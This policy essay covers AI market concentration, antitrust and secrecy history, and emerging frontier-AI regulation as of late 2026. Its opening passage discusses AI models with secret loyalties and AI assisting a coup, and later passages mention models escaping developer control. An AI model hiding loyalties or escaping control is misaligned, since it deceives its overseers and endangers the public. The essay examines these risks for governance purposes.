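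Secrecy makes exclusive access more likely and gives outsiders fewer chances to find a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing frontier systems with several institutions, checking models for secret loyalties and setting rules for what governments may do with advanced AI. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible under a single national project. A private developer with a large hidden lead poses a similar danger, so leaving AI companies alone wouldn't solve the problem.

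The argument is a forecast, and its strength depends on how completely AI could replace people in the armed forces and government. AI could also make a coup harder if models refused to help with one, but they would have to keep refusing under pressure from the people who control them. A coup is not a lawful use of Claude. But the Defense Department's demand that Claude be available for all lawful uses would leave officials to decide what counts as lawful, perhaps on a classified network where no outsider could object.

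### When security ties protected companies

Companies that the armed forces depend on have often escaped antitrust enforcement, at least for a while. O'Keefe sorted his twelve historical cases partly by whether the government acted or held back. The government retreated furthest from enforcement during the Second World War. Thurman Arnold, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had been suing large companies on an unusual scale, and the War and Navy Departments complained that his cases disrupted production. President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 until June 1945, and the Justice Department postponed about 25 cases. When Arnold tried to prosecute railways for price fixing in 1943, the government stopped him, citing national defence, and he resigned.

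Foreign policy similarly protected the oil companies. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven companies, five American and two European, which had agreed to divide markets and fix prices. His security advisers objected that a prosecution would help Soviet propaganda. Iran had nationalised British oil interests the year before, and the State Department wanted the big companies to form a consortium to handle Iranian oil. Truman reduced the criminal case to a civil one, and the Eisenhower administration gave the companies antitrust immunity for producing oil in Iran. The Defense Department gave AT&T similar help in keeping its equipment maker in 1956.

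The government has even helped to create a dominant company. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its powerful long-distance radio transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. US naval officers persuaded it not to, because Britain already controlled many of the world's undersea telegraph cables. General Electric bought Marconi's American business instead and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA limited foreign ownership to 20% and let a government representative, at first an admiral, attend board meetings.

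Over the next two years RCA and its partners, including AT&T and Westinghouse, pooled most of the important American radio patents. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA. RCA kept long-distance radio out of foreign hands, as the Navy had wanted, but the government took eleven years to challenge the combination its own officers had encouraged. A government that helps an AI developer outgrow its foreign rivals may be as slow to restrain it.

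Companies still make this kind of argument. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its lawsuit to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper, a rival maker of network equipment. A column in The Washington Times (2025) said intelligence agencies had urged the department to support the merger so that the combined company could compete with China's Huawei. One column is weak evidence of why the department settled. But JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*, a legal commentary, advises technology companies to combine their economic arguments with a story about their value to the nation.

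### When the state used antitrust for security

The government has also used antitrust law to get hold of strategic technology. In 1940 it challenged an agreement that divided the market for military optical instruments between the American company Bausch & Lomb and Germany's Carl Zeiss. The settlement left Bausch & Lomb with patents it had held on Zeiss's behalf.

The government's action on synthetic rubber in 1942 bears more directly on AI. Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreed with the German chemical company I.G. Farben to stay out of most of the chemical business. It gave I.G. Farben, which was withholding the know-how for one synthetic rubber, the know-how for another. After Japan cut the United States off from natural rubber, the Justice Department sued. Under the settlement, Standard Oil broke off its ties with I.G. Farben, and companies the two had jointly owned had to license their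 rubber patents free of charge for the rest of the war. This was one of the few times antitrust law quickly opened a strategic technology to other companies, but it took a real cartel and a national emergency.

In these two cases, the conduct that broke the law also caused the security problem. O'Keefe found only one case in which the government used antitrust to pursue an unrelated security aim, and even that began as an ordinary competition case. The Justice Department had prepared a suit against the United Fruit Company, which dominated the banana trade, but the government suspended it for foreign policy reasons. The government later revived the plan to look less friendly to the company, a large landowner in Guatemala. The department sued in July 1954, days after a US-backed coup had removed Guatemala's president. In 1958 United Fruit agreed to create a competitor from its own assets.

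Such cases are rare, which is some reassurance that officials won't use an antitrust suit to punish an AI developer for refusing military work. But O'Keefe warns that twelve cases is a small sample and that officials may not have recorded sensitive motives. Fischer and colleagues also point to legal limits. For example, judges review antitrust settlements under the Tunney Act, though it's unclear whether they can take national security into account. Officials also have easier tools than antitrust law, which the department didn't need when it blacklisted Anthropic.

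### How secrecy and antitrust interfere with each other

Classified work can make an antitrust case harder to win. If a developer's best model ran only on secret government networks, competitors couldn't tell what it could do, and a court would struggle to decide which other models belonged in the same market. New suppliers would also need security clearances before they could bid. The government would then be the developer's main customer and decide who could compete with it.

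Antitrust remedies create conflicts too. A court might order a dominant developer to license its model to rivals, but export controls could bar those rivals from giving their foreign researchers access to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that remedies against AI laboratories could disrupt systems or oversight that national security depends on. A developer could use that warning as a defence against any break-up.

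The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, suggests a narrower approach, in which competition authorities consider national security where it changes market conditions but do not treat it as a separate goal. If a government bans a foreign supplier of AI models, the remaining suppliers face less competition, so a merger between two of them does more harm. Security would then sometimes be a reason for stricter enforcement. Competition can also improve security, because a state with several suppliers pays less and depends less on any one of them.

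### China's action against Ant and Alibaba

China showed in 2020 and 2021 how quickly a state with few checks on its power can restrain a technology company. Ant Group ran Alipay, one of the country's two main payment apps, and was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. The regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

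Regulators had a serious reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but funded only about 2% of them, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of joint loans. Ant would have had to increase the amount it funded itself from about 34 billion yuan to 510 billion if the rule had applied to all its consumer lending.

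In December 2020 the competition regulator began investigating Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its platform. On 10 April 2021, after 107 days, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. Two days later, regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. By the end of 2021 Alibaba's shares were worth less than half what they were in October 2020, though Beijing's campaign against other technology companies contributed to the fall. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

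American and European regulators also object to exclusive contracts like Alibaba's, but would have needed years to finish such a case. The Chinese state could see what both companies were doing, had the authority to stop it and acted in time, but it did not meet the test of reversal. Alibaba accepted its fine the day the regulator announced it. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt Ant's share sale, and no independent court examined whether he did so because of the loans or because of Ma's speech. Judge Lin had to answer much the same question about Anthropic, and she could rule that the government had punished a company for criticising it.

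## Which rules could act earlier than antitrust and secrecy orders?

Courts can enforce antitrust law only after misconduct, and the government can issue an invention secrecy order only after someone files a patent application. Lawmakers can write rules that apply once a company reaches a certain size or trains a model above a certain scale, even if it has done nothing wrong. Some of these rules govern how large companies treat competitors and customers. Others require developers to report what they have built, and a few proposals would let the government stop a model.

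### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Even if the Commission hasn't proved harm, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above competitors' and must let customers take their data elsewhere.

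Even so, the act was slow to have any effect. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation, so most changes became visible only in March 2024, 16 months after the act entered into force, according to the European Commission's first review of the law. The Commission can also reverse a designation, as it did for Meta's Marketplace in 2025, the year after Meta asked.

The act covers only certain services, such as search engines, browsers and operating systems. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission decided in 2026 not to add generative AI for now. As a white paper by ICLE, an American research centre, points out, a company that sells only AI models therefore falls outside the act, however large it becomes, unless its product fits an existing category.

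ChatGPT might fall under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, because it can search the web to answer a prompt, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. That law deals with illegal content and risks to the public, and it doesn't require OpenAI to treat competitors fairly. But the Commission could try a similar argument under the DMA.

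The DMA already affects AI through the companies it does cover. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes two decisions the Commission made against Google in July 2026. One requires Google to let competing AI assistants respond to a spoken command and act inside other apps on Android phones, as Gemini can. The other requires Google to share search data with AI services that search the web. The Commission reached both decisions six months after opening proceedings, whereas the American search case took almost five years to reach a decision that Google must share data. This comparison somewhat overstates the DMA's speed, since Google had owed the underlying duties since March 2024. Google has appealed and asked the court to suspend the decisions in the meantime.

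The Commission may apply its gatekeeper rules to cloud computing next. It has been investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers, although neither meets the usual size thresholds. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November that officials were about to designate both. Microsoft complains that officials are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. According to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, the duties will probably include limits on customer lock-in, which would help AI developers that want to change cloud providers. If the decision came in December, the two companies would have until June 2027 to comply.

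### Equal terms for customers who are also competitors

A developer that sells access to a model and also competes with its customers can hurt them without cutting them off. It might answer their requests more slowly, or give its own applications new features first. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a duty to serve similar customers equally. It would apply only if many products depended on the model, switching was expensive, and the developer competed with the makers of those products.

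Auditors would check compliance by sending the same kinds of request through different routes. They might measure the time within which 95% of requests are answered. If that time is 2 seconds for the developer's own assistant and 2.4 for a competitor's, the gap is 20%. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps of more than 15% that last a week, unless the developer can show an objective reason, such as a shorter distance between its servers. The developer would also have to record how a model chooses among outside tools and services, and whether any provider paid to have its own favored.

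Under such a rule, competitors wouldn't have to prove why a developer treated them worse, which is where American refusal-to-deal cases usually fail. Auditors could find the unequal treatment within weeks, without needing the model's weights.

European competition law is moving the same way. According to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026), guidelines the Commission issued in September 2026 apply the Android Auto ruling's principle to software interfaces that dominant companies build for outsiders. In June, the Commission had ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp pending a final decision.

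### Separating clouds from models

A stricter rule would keep cloud companies out of the model business. Narechania and Sitaraman include this kind of separation among the tools American law has long applied to networks and utilities. They argue that the industry's companies and layers change much more slowly than its models, so AI does not change too fast for such rules.

In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves. A railway with its own coal mines could otherwise give competing mines too few wagons or charge them more. The Supreme Court weakened the rule in 1909 by letting railways hold shares in coal companies whose coal they carried.

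Separating cloud companies from model developers would have the same weakness if the rule allowed large investments such as Amazon's in Anthropic. If it banned them, independent developers would lose some of their richest backers and might fall further behind. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and would lose the savings from running them together. Separation would stop a cloud company from denying computing power to a rival laboratory, but it wouldn't limit what any laboratory did with the computers it rented.

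### Breaking up a monopoly without proving fault

Senator Philip Hart proposed the best-known American no-fault law in 1972. His Industrial Reorganization Act would have presumed monopoly power in any of three situations:

- Four or fewer companies made at least half the sales in a market.
- Competitors had not seriously competed on price for three years in a row.
- A company had earned more than 15% a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years in a row.

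Under the bill, which Congress never passed, a company could have avoided a break-up by showing that its power came only from valid patents or that dividing it would lose substantial economies of scale.

The developer in the earlier example, with 75% of frontier revenue, would meet the first condition, and the government would not have to prove exclusionary conduct, the issue on which it would otherwise lose. The developer might meet that condition even with a much smaller share, because its closest rivals' sales count too. Companies that are still losing money would meet the profit condition too late. Developers would also have strong arguments about scale, since two successor companies would each have to pay for training.

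Britain has used a power of this kind. In March 2009, after a two-year investigation, its Competition Commission ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports. BAA hadn't broken competition law, but the regulator found that owning the airports together harmed competition. BAA fought the order in court and didn't sell Stansted until 2013. So a no-fault law removes the need to prove misconduct, but a break-up can still take years.

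A market-share threshold could also encourage developers close to the limit to sell less and keep more computing power for their own research. This would lower their market share but increase their private lead.

### Do early rules delay products or protect incumbents?

Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) has "delayed features and unclear benefits" in its headline. In the best-known example, Apple blamed the DMA in June 2024 for holding back its AI features in the EU. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Companies can also use such delays as bargaining pressure, so the law isn't necessarily the whole cause. As for benefits, the Commission says that smaller browsers have gained users because phones now show people a choice of browsers.

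Access rules can also strengthen the company they regulate. If every AI assistant can work well on Android, a competitor has less reason to build its own operating system, and Google keeps control of the one they all share. Reporting and audit duties are harder on start-ups, because a company with billions in revenue can hire compliance staff more easily. Most of the laws and bills on frontier AI therefore reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues or research budgets. That protects start-ups, but it also exempts a small company from those duties if it discovers a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

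### What developers must report

The EU AI Act sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can challenge them in the EU's courts.

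California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described when the law was still a bill. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties if a company breaks its published commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

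Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) calls the first such requirement in any state. The audits start in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. They check whether a developer complies, so one that wrote weak rules for itself could pass without being safe. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer could also replace its best model several times between audits.

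The laws differ most over models that a developer uses only for its own work, which could give it a private lead. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this describes a model that helps only with research. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have to wait until the company sold that model or something built on it before acting.

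None of the three state laws creates an agency that can order a developer to stop. The laws help most by letting the state see what developers are doing, but the state usually learns only what a developer chose to write down.

### Voluntary promises and the FTC's demands

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Ten days later officials suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is not legally binding, so a court cannot order a company to let the auditor in.

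The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents whether or not a developer has signed anything. It is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for records on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source told Axios that the agency also plans to question top executives.

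The FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something important to their choice, such as how well it tests its models. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could therefore help enforce voluntary promises. If a developer advertised that it followed the White House accord but didn't, the agency could call the advertising deceptive.

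METR saw Anthropic's records by invitation, whereas the FTC can demand records and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But the FTC would struggle to show that a research model nobody can buy deceives or harms consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, so it often settles for an order and collects penalties if the company violates it. The agency's independence is also in doubt because Chairman Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

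### Two federal bills and the power to halt a model

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered Congress a draft law under which large developers would issue a risk report every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than those on sale. Outside evaluators would see the unredacted report and could publish their disagreements. The draft covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

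The draft bill became public in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report based on Politico's, evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework, isn't on that list. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

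The main alternative is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without going to a judge first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

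Both bills would have changed the Fable 5 affair, in which Anthropic had its best models switched off for nearly three weeks without a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who issued an order because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to state the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order. The order could also have stopped American employees from using the model for research, which the export directive apparently did not do. But the bill's limits apply only to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still have used export controls by citing a different security concern.

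Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act within hours, which reduces the risk of acting too late, but a mistaken 45-day halt would use up more than a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic's draft guards against that mistake by requiring a judge to decide first. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, so the delay might be short if the evidence were ready. Proving an imminent catastrophe would be harder, because the company holds the most useful evidence.

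Critics quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* think the draft sets the standard of proof far too high. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says the government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who is less critical, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but accepts that limits on emergency powers make some sense if you don't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The dispute over Fable 5 and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic somewhat support that argument, though Anthropic benefits from it.

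Both bills depend on good evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license them and have them assess the largest developers continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time. Anthropic's draft would require only registration, and Bullock fears that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding reviews. Licensed evaluators would still need methods that work, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan by OpenAI, warned that the proposed audits and evaluations rely on methods that don't exist yet.

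The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two gaps. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then two years later a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the act wouldn't apply. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little about a government that used a powerful model against its own citizens under a law that allowed it.

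The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule and status | What triggers it | Who acts | How soon | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act (in force) | A service's size, or a finding that businesses depend on it | European Commission | Duties start six months after designation | EU courts |
| EU AI Act (in force for general-purpose models) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | European Commission | Developer must notify within two weeks | EU courts |
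| California's SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | Developer reports; Attorney General can sue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California courts |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | Developer reports; Attorney General can sue | 72 hours | New York courts |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The annual audit date | Independent auditor | Once a year | Illinois courts, if the state sues |
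| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | The company and its auditor | No legal deadline | Nobody |
| FTC inquiry (collecting evidence in October) | Suspected deception or unfair harm | FTC | By the date in each demand | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | At once in an emergency | Administrative hearing, then federal courts |
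| Anthropic's draft (not law) | Imminent risk from three listed causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | When the judge rules | Federal appeals court |
| Hart's no-fault bill (never passed) | High concentration, weak price competition or lasting high profits | A special agency and court | Probably years | Supreme Court |

### The bills after the midterm elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 2026, and any still unpassed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November. Semafor reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bipartisan bill, while Bernie Sanders plans one to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

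State laws are the main bargaining point. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should block state rules only in return for a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Several critics think Anthropic's own draft does not meet that standard.

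*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, which the July bill did not list as a catastrophic risk.
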